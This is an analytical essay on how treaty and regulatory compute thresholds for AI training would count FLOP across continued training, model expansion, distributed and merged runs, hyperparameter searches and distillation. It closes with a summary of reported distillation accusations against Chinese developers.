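Pistillo and Villalobos wrongly claim that, with fine-tuning counted above 15 per cent, models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 operations would come within the American threshold of 10^26. Adding 15 per cent to such a model brings the total to about 1.7 × 10^25, less than a fifth of the threshold. To reach 10^26, the developer would have to add 8.5 × 10^25, more than five times the original training. The smallest model that could reach the threshold with a 15 per cent addition is one of about 8.7 × 10^25. The figure of 1.5 × 10^25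 looks like 15 per cent of the threshold, which is how much fine-tuning a model already at 10^26 would need before the fine-tuning counted.

The mistake affects their case that the rule is easy to enforce. They argue that regulators would have few developers to watch, because fewer than ten had models above 1.5 × 10^25. But a smaller model can also cross the threshold if its developer keeps training it. Composer 2 shows this, since Cursor added about three times the compute it inherited. A regulator would have to watch for large additions of compute to any model, however small it was at the start.

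### Enlarging a trained network

A developer can also add new parameters to a trained network, either derived from the old ones or set separately, and then train the larger network. This is called model expansion. The larger network learns faster than a new one of the same size because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos collect experiments in which this saved between 20 and 76 per cent of the compute. One method saved 22.5 per cent on GPT-2 Medium, a small language model, and another saved 76.4 per cent on an image classifier. In one comparison, the enlarged models needed about half the compute to match ordinary ones, although training the small starting model had taken only 1 per cent of the total.

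Expanding a model raises two separate problems. The first is whether to add together the compute used before and after the expansion. For example, a developer might train a network of 5 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, then double its size and train the result on another 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The larger network still contains what the smaller one learned, which is the reason for starting from it, though the developer may say that doubling the parameters makes it a different model. A count that follows the parameters from one network to the next includes both runs and gives 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP.

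The other problem remains even if a tribunal adds up every operation. A developer who saves half the compute may need only 6 × 10^23 FLOP in total to match a model trained the ordinary way with 1.2 × 10^24. Every run has already been counted, so only a different limit can deal with this. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering the American threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 when a developer uses expansion, or to 2 × 10^25 to be cautious, and reducing the European one in the same proportion.

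That would lower the Scher limit to 5 × 10^23 or 2 × 10^23 FLOP for enlarged models. One reduced figure can't fit savings that range from 20 to 76 per cent. A developer whose method saves only 20 per cent would have to stop at 5 × 10^23, even though its model would be equivalent to an ordinary one trained with about 6.3 × 10^23, which is well within the law. Most of the experiments also used small models, and the paper acknowledges that the studies behind its estimates were not designed to measure these savings. The evidence justifies asking developers to declare that they have enlarged a network, but it seems too weak to support a separate prohibition.

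### A model that was already over the limit

Many models used more than 10^24 FLOP in training before any treaty existed. Scher and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, the latter at about 5 × 10^24. Suppose a state joins the treaty with a lawful model of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and its developer then trains that model in three more runs of 6 × 10^22 each. The three runs add 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 6 per cent of the original, and bring the model's total to 3.18 × 10^24.

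The 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the earlier model don't count towards the Scher draft's 10^24 limit. If they did, the developer would be in breach as soon as it resumed training. The draft gives existing models their own ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for each post-training run, and that ceiling would be pointless if every further run were already unlawful. The paper's illustration of the thresholds also describes the prohibition as covering "new training" above 10^24. International law doesn't forbid a treaty from counting the earlier compute, since the original run would remain lawful and the breach would lie in training the model again.

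That leaves the three new runs, each of which is 60 per cent of the post-training ceiling, for a total of 1.8 times the ceiling. If they count together, the developer exceeds the ceiling two thirds of the way through the second run, and the whole of the third is unlawful. If they count separately, the developer may keep doing runs of this size without ever exceeding the ceiling. The other two rules wouldn't stop this developer soon. Even if instalments are added together, the developer would pass the 15 per cent mark (4.5 × 10^23) only in the eighth run, and one third of the original (10^24) only in the seventeenth.

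Under the draft's present wording, the result depends on the evidence of what the developer planned. If the developer prepared one dataset and one schedule and split them into three, the word "run" can fairly cover all three parts, and the breach is proven. If the developer decided on each run after seeing how the previous version performed, the accused state should win, because no single run passed the ceiling and the state had no notice that the total would count. A single allowance for all post-training since the treaty took effect would be a better rule, but adopting it would change the text, which a tribunal shouldn't do by interpretation.

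Models that were below the limit when the treaty began need different treatment. Suppose a treaty has Al Ramiah's limit of 10^25 FLOP and no separate ceiling for post-training. A developer finishes a model of 6 × 10^24 FLOP the month before the treaty takes effect, then adds another 6 × 10^24 afterwards. If the old FLOP didn't count, the developer could lawfully reach 1.2 × 10^25, and every checkpoint from before the treaty could receive another 10^25. States that expected the treaty would have a strong reason to stockpile partly trained models. Counting the old compute removes that incentive and still leaves the developer 4 × 10^24 FLOP to use.

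Together, the two answers can leave a model just over the limit with more room for further training than a model just under it. Under the Scher figures, if old compute counts for models below the limit and models above it get a separate allowance of 10^23, a model that entered the treaty at 1.1 × 10^24 could take another 10^23, while one that entered at 9.9 × 10^23 could take only 10^22. Giving every existing model an allowance of at least 10^23 would fix this, but it would let a few models finish slightly over the limit.

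### When the count starts again

Once FLOP from earlier training count toward a model's total, very little should remove them. The earlier training remains in the parameters when a model is released, renamed, enlarged or transferred to a new owner. For example, SpaceX announced in April 2026 that it planned to buy Cursor, but Moonshot's training will remain in the parameters of Cursor's Composer whoever owns the company.

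Starting from random parameters resets the count. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* announces a larger model that the company is training from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much total compute. K2.5's FLOP would not count toward that model's total, although the new run will be far over the limit without them. Replacing only part of a network does not reset the count. Cursor added some new layers to Composer 2, with fresh starting values, and trained them along with the rest to make the finished model run faster. If that reset the count, any developer could exclude the earlier training of a trillion-parameter network by adding a few layers.

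The count should also include only the training that led to the model in question. Cursor started Composer 2.5 from the same K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2, not from Composer 2 itself. Cursor says its own additional training makes up 85 per cent of the new model's compute, which is between five and six times the base. If the base is 1 unit, Composer 2 has a total of 4 and Composer 2.5 about 6.7. Adding all of Cursor's training on K2.5 to the base would give 9.7, which is not the total for either model. The count should likewise exclude whatever K2's developers did after the near-end checkpoint, because that work went into K2 and not K2.5.

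If the allowance of 10^23 FLOP for old models were renewed every year, a model could gain 10^24 FLOP in ten years, as much as the treaty permits for a new one. Developers do need to fix faults and update what a model knows, but a single allowance covers a lot of that work. For a network with 32 billion active parameters, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train on about 520 billion tokens. By Pistillo and Villalobos's figures, an update rarely takes more than 1 per cent of pre-training, or 3 × 10^22 FLOP for the model in the example, so the allowance covers three of the largest ordinary updates and hundreds of small ones. After that, the developer could ask the Technical Body for an exception.

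A serious practical drawback of a lasting count is the record-keeping and inspection it would require. Cursor trains Composer on its users' interactions and ships an improved version several times a day. If each update took 10^21 FLOP and there were five a day, each would be a tenth of the level at which the Scher draft requires a report, and together they would use up the allowance in twenty days. A rule that ignored small runs would miss all of this training. Counting it would require the developer to keep a running total for each model and inspectors to check that total against the chips' activity, including at sites too small for the draft to monitor.

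## Runs carried out in parallel and then combined

A model's running total is easy to define when each run starts from the last checkpoint, because a single chain of training leads to the model. Developers can also run several computations in parallel and combine the results into one model, so that several chains lead to it.

Almost all large training is parallel to some degree. Ordinarily, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the network and work on different text. They pool their corrections after every step, so the copies stay identical. Nobody would call each group's work a separate run. Newer methods let the copies differ for longer, and some combine them only after training ends. This makes it easier for a developer to argue that each part was a separate run.

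### Training in several places

The best-known way to train one model in several places is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google published in 2023. Every site begins with the same parameters and trains on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps. Each site then sends a coordinating program the difference between its new and starting parameters. The program combines these differences, updates a master copy and sends it back to every site for the next round. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports that DiLoCo cut communication more than a hundredfold, while the models stayed competitive with ordinarily trained ones and sometimes outperformed them.

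In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed the need for the sites to keep pace with one another. They trained a network of 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using eight groups of chips and about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. It averaged 69.8 on a set of text benchmarks, against 70.1 for ordinary training, a difference small enough to be noise. They also tested networks of up to 9 billion parameters on much less text.

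The method was designed to cope with hardware failures. In its designers' simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, ordinary training spent 58 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 88 per cent for the eight-group version. A developer therefore has a sound engineering reason to train this way, and doing so is not evidence that it wants to avoid a limit.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest example, a network of 72 billion parameters that separate participants trained over ordinary internet connections on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half of the Scher limit. Participants could join and leave freely, and they exchanged compressed updates every 30 steps. The model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained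 in data centres on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6 against 84.3. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in data and training recipe, so the comparison shows that the method works at this size but not how much it reduces quality.

Hyperdimensional's earlier essay, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, questioned whether data centres with different owners could train one model together. Covenant-72B largely removes that doubt. The essay also argued that spreading training over many sites would undermine compute thresholds. That is a fair criticism of rules that measure each site or cloud customer separately, but a rule that counts all the FLOP behind a model gives the same total however many sites are used.

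### Training experts separately

A mixture-of-experts network uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token. Each layer contains several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router chooses which of them handle a given token. Developers normally train the experts and the router together. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) instead starts with copies of one existing model, trains each copy on a different subject in complete isolation, and then merges them into a mixture of experts for a final round of joint training.

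In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) made that final round optional. They trained a shared model of 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public text. They then attached each expert to a frozen copy of that model and trained the expert on 50 billion tokens of its own data. Because the experts all learned to work with the same frozen copy, they also worked with each other. A version with four experts averaged 47.8 across 24 tasks. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same number of FLOP and 51.5 with twice as many.

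Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues applied the idea to post-training in *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026). They took a finished 7-billion-parameter model and trained separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The combined model scored 49.1 overall, against 50.5 for a model retrained on everything at once. Most of the loss was in code, where it scored 49.9 against 59.6, but it did slightly better on safety.

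None of these studies combined experts at close to treaty scale. The full FlexOlmo model, with eight experts, took roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP to train, including the shared starting model, which is about a sixteenth of the Scher limit.

### Averaging parameters

Developers can also combine networks of the same design by averaging them, parameter by parameter. This works when the networks started from the same parameters and training hasn't changed those parameters much. Two networks that started from different random parameters usually store what they learn in different places, so a plain average tends to be useless.

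Morrison and colleagues tried averaging models instead of joining experts. They made separate versions of their 7-billion-parameter model for the four subjects, using only post-training, and averaged them. The averaged model scored 36.9, better than the original model's 31.3 but well below the 47.8 from post-training a single model on all four subjects. When they also gave the versions continued pre-training on their subjects, the averaged model scored only 6.5, against 50.5 for the fully retrained model. Shi and colleagues found a smaller loss, with scores of 39.6 for a plain average and 42.2 for a weighted one.

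On this evidence, simple averaging fails as the separate parts receive more training, so it is an unlikely way to build a model above 10^24 FLOP from large pieces. Averaging is common at the end of a single run, however. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six checkpoints of one pre-training run, saved about 1.6 billion tokens apart, which produced a better model than any of the six. This took no extra training, so a count should include the run's FLOP once, however many checkpoints were averaged.

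### What joins the parts

Exchanged updates are the strongest link between computations. After the first exchange, each site trains parameters that the other sites helped to produce, so no site is building its own model. That would satisfy the tax courts' interdependence test, because one site's work would be pointless without the others'. It also fits the Scher definition of a training run, since eight sites that share updates are optimising the parameters of one AI.

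The rest of the draft fits this reading. Article II treats chips in different places as a single cluster if their owners have networked them "to perform workloads together". The commentary by Scher and colleagues explains that the definition also limits a cluster's memory to prevent "illicit distributed training". If each site's work were a separate run, training spread over several sites would be lawful whenever each site stayed below the training limit, and the drafters would have had much less to guard against. When sites exchange updates, there is only one run, so it would not help the accused state to repeat that the treaty has a rule for adding chips together but none for adding runs.

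Shared starting parameters are a much weaker link between runs. Tens of thousands of models descend from Meta's Llama, and counting them all as one run would make no sense. Models with a common ancestor become one model only when somebody combines them.

Joining the parts can take little or no training. Morrison and colleagues trained only the router, on 5 per cent of their fine-tuning data. FlexOlmo scored 46.7 with no training after the experts were combined, and 47.8 when Shi and colleagues also tuned the router. A tribunal that looked only at the size of the last step would miss almost all the training that went into the model.

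Parallel division is the clearest case for aggregation because it removes the best arguments for counting the June run separately, which are that the January run produced a complete, usable model and that the developer then had two months to change its plans. When sites exchange updates, there is no finished model at each site and no pause between runs. Separately trained experts are a somewhat weaker case for aggregation because each can run without the others, though each may be a poor model by itself. In the FlexOlmo tests, the model trained further on code alone averaged 27.5, against 36.9 for the public model it started from.

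Attaching each expert to the same frozen model also shows that the developer plans to combine them, because it prepares each expert to fit with the others. That choice appears in the training code that states must submit before a monitored run, so an accuser would not need an internal memo to show the plan.

### Eight experts in one model

Suppose a developer trains eight experts with 2 × 10^23 FLOP each and then combines them. Each expert uses a fifth of the Scher limit of 10^24 FLOP, but together they use 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and exceed it. The other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set limits of 10^25 FLOP or higher, so this total would stay under those limits.

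The compute used to train the shared starting model also counts, but only once. If it took 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the total is 1.9 × 10^24. Adding it separately to each expert would give 4 × 10^24, more than half of which nobody performed. American tax courts refuse to invent things in this way.

As with the June run, the Scher draft's post-training ceiling might prohibit the eight experts even if their compute is not added together, because each uses twice the 10^23 FLOP that the ceiling allows. If a tribunal applied the ceiling only to models older than the agreement, as the commentary suggests, the result would depend on whether the experts count as one run.

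The developer would say that the experts were eight separate AIs while they trained, and that joining them wasn't training if it changed no parameters. On that view, no run passed the limit. The argument is weak when one developer designed all eight to fit together, because the "AI" whose parameters the runs optimised was the combined model from the start. It is much stronger when independent owners each add an expert to a public model, perhaps months apart and without knowing how many others will follow. FlexOlmo is meant for that kind of cooperation. A limit on each run may not cover such cooperation, while a limit on the total computation behind a model would.

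The breach also occurs at different times under the two limits. If the developer trains the eight experts at the same speed, as one planned run, the total passes 10^24 when each is 62.5 per cent complete, before a combined model exists. If the limit applies to the model, the breach occurs when the experts are joined. The inspector then has all the parts, which avoids the difficulty in *China – Auto Parts* of predicting which car a part will end up in. But by then there is very little computation left to stop. Approving the experts in advance, on the basis of their code, would work better.

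If the experts are trained in eight countries, each state could say that its own developer used only 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Article IV forbids states from letting anyone "conduct" a run above the limit, and it is unclear whether a participant who performs an eighth of a run conducts it. Adding "or take part in" after "conduct" would remove the doubt.

### Runs that leave nothing in the model

Developers also do a lot of training that never becomes part of a finished model:

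- *Hyperparameter searches.* They usually keep only the best of the variants.
- *Repeated seeds.* They train the same network several times from different random numbers to see how much the result depends on chance.
- *Failed runs.* They abandon a run because the training became unstable or someone found a mistake in the data.
- *Comparison models.* They train a model only to measure another against it. Shi and colleagues trained two ordinary mixtures of experts for this purpose, one of them with twice the FLOP of FlexOlmo.

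These runs pass on information, such as which setting works, but no parameters. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would probably not count them, because it measures the training compute of the "complete model". For a fine-tuned model, it adds up the original training, the fine-tuning and the computation used to prepare the data.

Counting by model can matter even within one run. Suppose training becomes unstable at 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the developer goes back to a checkpoint at 5 × 10^23 and finishes with another 4.5 × 10^23. The chips have performed 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP, but only 9.5 × 10^23 contributed to the model. The developer would probably exceed a limit on "a run" but would not exceed one on the model.

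The Scher draft lists "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters" among its examples of a training run, which makes searches harder to leave out. An accuser would argue that the whole search is one run, because each trial already fits the general definition and the phrase would add nothing unless it joined the trials together. The developer would answer that the examples also include pre-training and fine-tuning, which fit the general definition too, so the list only illustrates the definition and shows that search trials are not exempt.

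### Eight trials with one kept

Suppose the developer splits the same amount of computation across eight trial models, using 2 × 10^23 FLOP for each, then keeps the best and deletes the rest. The search exceeds the limit if it counts as one run of 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but stays well below it if each trial counts as a separate run.

| Work, at 2 × 10^23 FLOP per part | Largest single part | Total behind the finished model | All the work |
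|---|---|---|---|
| Eight sites that exchange updates | 2 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Eight experts joined, leaving out the shared start | 2 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Eight trials with one kept | 2 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^24 |

The purpose of the limit favours the developer. The surviving model has had the same amount of training as any other model trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and its only added advantage is better settings. Those settings may improve it a good deal, but so can a better method that an engineer reads about in a published paper, and the draft covers improved methods in its separate restrictions on research.

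The seven rejected models are closer to the failed experiments the EU leaves out than to the rejected training samples whose computation it counts. The accuser could reply that the developer needed all eight trials to find the best model, just as a provider has to generate the samples it rejects to find the ones it keeps. But the kept samples go into training, whereas the developer learns from the rejected models only that they were worse.

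The wording of the Scher draft therefore tends to support counting the whole search, although its purpose suggests the opposite. Since a breach can expose a country to attack, a tribunal should want clearer wording before it treats seven deleted models as part of an eighth. Drafters who want to limit searches could set a separate ceiling for them.

Inspectors could not tell the eight experts from the eight trials by measuring chip use, because either project takes about 900,000 hours on an H100 at 50 per cent utilisation. They would have to check which parameters ended up in the finished model, which requires access to it and to the eight checkpoints. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) addresses the general problem of recognising divided workloads and concludes that detection is probably practical.

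If the developer also keeps the seven rejected models, the FLOP used to train them should count only if the developer later builds them into something else.

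## Models distilled from larger models

Distillation lets a developer build on an earlier model without copying its parameters. The developer trains a new model, the student, on text, probabilities or scores from the earlier one, the teacher. When a developer resumes training or merges runs, an inspector can compare saved parameters to see which run led to which. But a student may start from random parameters, so comparing its parameters with the teacher's would probably not show that the two are linked.

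Distillation lets a developer pass on some of the benefit of a very large run to a model whose own training is well within the limit. Whether a treaty prohibits that model depends on how much of the computation used to train the larger model counts toward the distilled model's total.

### What the teacher supplies

In the oldest form of distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every token that could come next in a text. After "the cat sat on the", for example, the teacher might give 60 per cent to "mat" and 15 per cent to "floor". Ordinary training shows a network only the token that actually came next. The developer needs the teacher's full set of probabilities at each position in the training text, so it must either hold the teacher's parameters or get help from the company that runs the teacher. Companies that sell access to a model usually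 reveal only the text it generates, or the probabilities of a few likely tokens.

Training a student on text the teacher wrote is easier to arrange, because it requires only an ordinary customer account. The most useful text is often a reasoning trace, in which a model works through a problem step by step before it answers.

The teacher can also score answers that the student writes during training, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. This is a form of reinforcement learning in which the teacher's score replaces an automatic check of the final answer. The student's training data may then contain nothing the teacher wrote, so an inspector who searched it for the teacher's text would miss the connection between the two models. But the teacher has to run throughout the training, which leaves records at the data centre or with the company that sells access to the teacher.

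### What distillation saves

The most thorough measurements come from researchers at Apple, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and had the students match the teachers' probabilities. In simplified form, their estimate of the cost is

FLOP ≈ 6 × student parameters × student tokens
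+ 2 × teacher parameters × student tokens
+ 6 × teacher parameters × teacher tokens

The three lines are the student's training, the teacher's predictions on the student's text, and the teacher's own training. Predicting takes only 2 FLOP per parameter because the teacher's parameters no longer change. If the teacher has more than three times as many parameters as the student, its predictions still take more computation than the student's training.

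Whether distillation saves compute depends on whether the teacher's training is counted. Busbridge and colleagues found that if a good teacher already exists and its training is not counted, distillation outperforms ordinary training until compute reaches a level that rises with the student's size, where ordinary training catches up. If the developer must first train a teacher and uses it for only one student, ordinary training with the same total compute always gives a model of the student's size a lower prediction error. The experiments were small by treaty standards. Training even their largest network on their largest amount of text would take only about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, so results near 10^24 FLOP are extrapolations.

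The last finding could help someone accuse a developer of splitting its training to avoid the limit. Suppose a developer trains a teacher and then a single student, each with 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Each run is below the limit in the Scher draft, but the total, 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, is above it. If the Apple results hold at that size, the developer could have made a better model by using all that compute for direct training, and the obvious reason not to is the limit. The evidence of avoidance is much weaker if the developer also sells the teacher or distils several students from it.

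Distilling reasoning ability may work differently. DeepSeek used text from its R1 model, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, to improve smaller models that Alibaba and Meta had already pre-trained. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists students with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters and reports that those built on Alibaba's Qwen models were trained on about 800,000 samples. DeepSeek reported that the students outperformed small models it had trained directly with reinforcement learning. If DeepSeek's account of its own work is right, developers have a good engineering reason to use distillation to teach small models to reason.

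This training probably took very little computation. If the samples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass over them would take about 8 × 10^20 FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter student. That is less than a tenth of the Scher draft's reporting threshold, and sixteen H100s could finish the pass in about 14 hours. A rule on continued training would add the FLOP that Alibaba spent on the starting model, but not the FLOP spent on R1.

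### Where students fall short

In the Apple experiments, improving the teacher helped the student up to a point, after which a better teacher produced a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap and attribute it to a difference in how much the two networks can learn, which can come from more than a difference in size. Some students outperformed their teachers, so a teacher's performance isn't a strict limit on its student's.

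Work on graders has found a similar problem. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that, for a student with 1.7 billion parameters, the strongest of the teachers it compared was the least effective. Weaker teachers brought quick gains at first, but the student soon stopped improving. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which small models trained on long reasoning traces from strong teachers consistently did worse than models trained by simpler methods. It also cites the remedy of putting a teacher of intermediate size between the large model and the small one. A developer who did this would add another model to the student's lineage, and a counting rule would have to deal with that model's training too.

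A FLOP count that treated every student as the equal of its teacher would therefore often be wrong.

### Four counting rules

Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 40 billion active parameters on 12.5 trillion tokens, using 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The teacher then writes a trillion tokens of training text, which takes 8 × 10^22. Finally, the developer trains a student of 10 billion parameters from random starting values on that text and 4 trillion tokens of human writing, using 3 × 10^23. Four rules for counting the student's compute give these results:

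- *Student only.* The count is 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 30 per cent of the limit in the Scher draft.
- *Student and data.* Adding the computation used to write the training text brings the count to 3.8 × 10^23. The EU uses this rule for text that isn't public.
- *Whole history.* Adding the teacher's training as well brings it to 3.38 × 10^24, more than three times the limit. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* counts this way.
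- *Multiplier.* Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for distilled models by the factor that distillation saves, which they put at up to about ten. Dividing the limit by ten has the same effect as multiplying the student's FLOP by ten, which gives 3 × 10^24.

The table adds two variations. In one, training the teacher took only 6 × 10^23 FLOP. In the other, the teacher is unchanged, but training the student took only 9 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating the text takes 8 × 10^22 FLOP in every case.

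| Rule | Original case | Smaller teacher | Smaller student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student only | 3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^22 |
| Student and data | 3.8 × 10^23 | 3.8 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| Whole history | 3.38 × 10^24 (over) | 9.8 × 10^23 | 3.17 × 10^24 (over) |
| Multiplier of 10, student's run only | 3 × 10^24 (over) | 3 × 10^24 (over) | 9 × 10^23 |

The whole-history rule and the multiplier give the same result in the original case but different results in both variations. With the smaller teacher, the multiplier prohibits a project whose total compute is below the limit. With the smaller student, it permits a model that learned from a teacher three times over the limit. If the multiplier also covered the data, the smaller student would exceed the limit too, at 1.7 × 10^24.

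The most natural reading of the Scher draft counts only the student's training. The teacher's training optimised a different AI's parameters, and generating text doesn't optimise any parameters. A tribunal could more easily count a grader's FLOP, because the grader runs as part of the process that optimises the student. If the student had started from a finished model instead of random numbers, its 3 × 10^23 FLOP would count as post-training and be three times the post-training ceiling, whatever the tribunal decided about the teacher.

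Adding the computation used to generate the data doesn't improve the student-only count much, because writing a text takes far less computation than training the model that writes it. In the original case, the text accounts for about 2 per cent of the computation in the whole history. If the student instead matched the teacher's probabilities on all 5 trillion tokens, the teacher's work would take 4 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the student's own training. The size of the addition therefore depends on the form of distillation, and it is a poor measure of how much the student gained. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size and training affected the student only through the teacher's quality, but a good teacher and a poor one of the same size use the same number of FLOP to write a page.

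### Counting the whole history

Aguirre bases his count on a "compute causal graph". For any output of a model, the graph contains every digital computation that could have changed that output if its result had been different. This includes the model's own training, the preparation of its data and the training of any model that helped to write the data. The same rule applies to each earlier model, and the tracing stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input. Leaving out a computation requires a clear reason to think it had no effect. Because the graph is a set of computations, a teacher that both wrote some of the data and graded the student's answers would count once.

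The main argument for this rule is that it removes the advantage of splitting work between a teacher and a student. A developer that used 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP on the two together would be over the limit, just as if it had trained one model directly. The Apple results also suggest the rule rarely understates what a model can do, because distillation does worse than direct training when the teacher's compute is included. But they also mean the rule will prohibit some models that are weaker than ordinary models below the limit.

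The smallest student of R1 has 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but a whole-history limit of 10^24 FLOP would prohibit it because its history includes the 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to produce R1. The rule also ignores how much the student learned from each source. A student trained on a trillion tokens of the teacher's text and one trained on a single page of it would both have to count the full 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

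That becomes a practical problem when developers train on text from the internet, because a good deal of it now comes from AI models. Aguirre's exception for human changes would cover an article that a journalist drafted with a chatbot and then rewrote, but it might not cover one that somebody copied unchanged. Nobody could sort trillions of tokens this way. If training on even a few pages from a large model meant counting that model's training compute, most new language models would exceed 10^24 FLOP before their own training began. For a similar reason, the EU does not count the compute used to generate public synthetic data.

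A treaty could instead trace the history back to a fixed date, such as September 2021, with a safe harbour for any run that starts from random parameters and uses only data that provably existed before then. A developer could use dated archives to prove compliance and wouldn't need to judge who wrote each page. However, the model would have no information about later years. If the developer later trained the model on recent news, it would have to account for the AI-written text in that news.

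Another objection is that the rule counts the same teacher many times. If a developer trained ten students on the same teacher-written text, each would have a count of 3.38 × 10^24 FLOP, and the ten counts would add up to 3.38 × 10^25, although the chips would have performed only about 6.1 × 10^24. Repeated counting is reasonable if the treaty limits how capable each model may become, because the tenth student learns as much from the teacher as the first did. Repeated counting would make no sense for a limit on the total computation that a country performs, and a tribunal shouldn't add the ten counts together.

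### How large the multiplier should be

With the multiplier, an inspector needs to establish only that distillation took place, not how much compute was used to train the teacher. This is an advantage when the teacher belongs to someone else, but the size of the multiplier is hard to choose.

Pistillo and Villalobos base their factor of ten on several comparisons. TinyBERT, an early distilled model, was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher. Orca learned from OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT with about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. In reinforcement learning, one related method matched an agent trained from scratch in nearly ten times fewer steps. These comparisons mostly show that students are smaller than their teachers or take less compute to train. They don't show that a student is as capable as its teacher, or how much compute an ordinary model would need to match the student.

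The same paper has a better comparison, between distilled and ordinary models. The best distilled models reached the same performance with 60 per cent less compute, a factor of 2.5. In the original case above, that factor would give the student 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP and leave it within the limit, whereas a factor of ten puts it at three times the limit. The student exceeds the limit if the factor is above about 3.3. Because the savings vary with the student, the teacher and the method, a tribunal could not defend any single figure as a measurement.

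Under the Scher limit, the factor of ten would cap distilled models at 10^23 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos counted hundreds of models above that level at the end of 2024. Only some were distilled, and inspectors would have to find out which. The treaty would also need to set a minimum amount of teacher-written text that triggers the multiplier. Otherwise, a developer at 2 × 10^23 FLOP could go from a fifth of the limit to twice the limit by adding a small amount of AI-written text to its training data.

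They also suggest regulating the student whenever the teacher is over the threshold, however little compute the student used. New York's 2025 bill worked in a similar way above a minimum cost. Their rule would miss the first loophole they describe, in which the teacher is below the threshold. It would cover another of their examples, in which a developer trains a large teacher, never releases it and sells only the student. Under a prohibition, training that hidden teacher would already be a breach, so the developer would be relying on inspectors not to find it.

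### Where the teacher came from

The case for counting a teacher's compute depends partly on whether the treaty allowed the teacher. Many of the strongest teachers will be models above 10^24 FLOP from before the treaty, which the Scher draft lets people keep using. A whole-history rule would prohibit new students of these models while leaving the models themselves in use. That seems hard to justify when the student is weaker than the teacher, because the teacher's abilities are already available. A student that combined several teachers or trained further could become more capable than any of them, and a treaty could respond by counting the student's training and data in full.

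If the developer trained the teacher in breach of the limit, letting it keep the student would make the breach worthwhile. Deleting the teacher wouldn't remove what the student had learned. A tribunal could order the student deleted as part of the remedy for training the teacher, without adding the two runs together, because international law requires a state that commits a wrongful act to restore the earlier situation as far as possible. This remedy would be harder to apply to a developer in another country that had bought the teacher's outputs without knowing where they came from.

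A teacher from a state that has not joined the treaty poses a different problem. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, describes a company that trains a teacher above the EU's 10^25 threshold, never offers it in the EU, and sells a smaller student there. He notes that the EU could still classify the student by its abilities, because the AI Act allows evidence other than compute. The Scher draft prohibits runs that a member state conducts or permits. A member state that allowed only the student's run would therefore have complied, even though the student's developer had gained from a run that no member could lawfully host. This is the strongest case for a rule that takes the teacher into account, but the evidence about the teacher's run would be in a country that inspectors cannot enter.

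Openly released teacher models are the hardest to control. Once a company has published a model's parameters, anyone can run it on their own chips and obtain its full output probabilities without the company having any record. If the teacher's training run counted toward each student's total, many students would be unlawful, and inspectors would have little chance of finding the small ones.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

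Since early 2026, American companies have accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models without permission. These disputes show what evidence distillation leaves when the teacher and student models belong to different companies, though no treaty limit is involved.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the developers used services that resell access.

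| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Evidence Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grades for use in reinforcement learning | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding and computer use | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
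| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data, technical infrastructure and timing that fitted its product plans |

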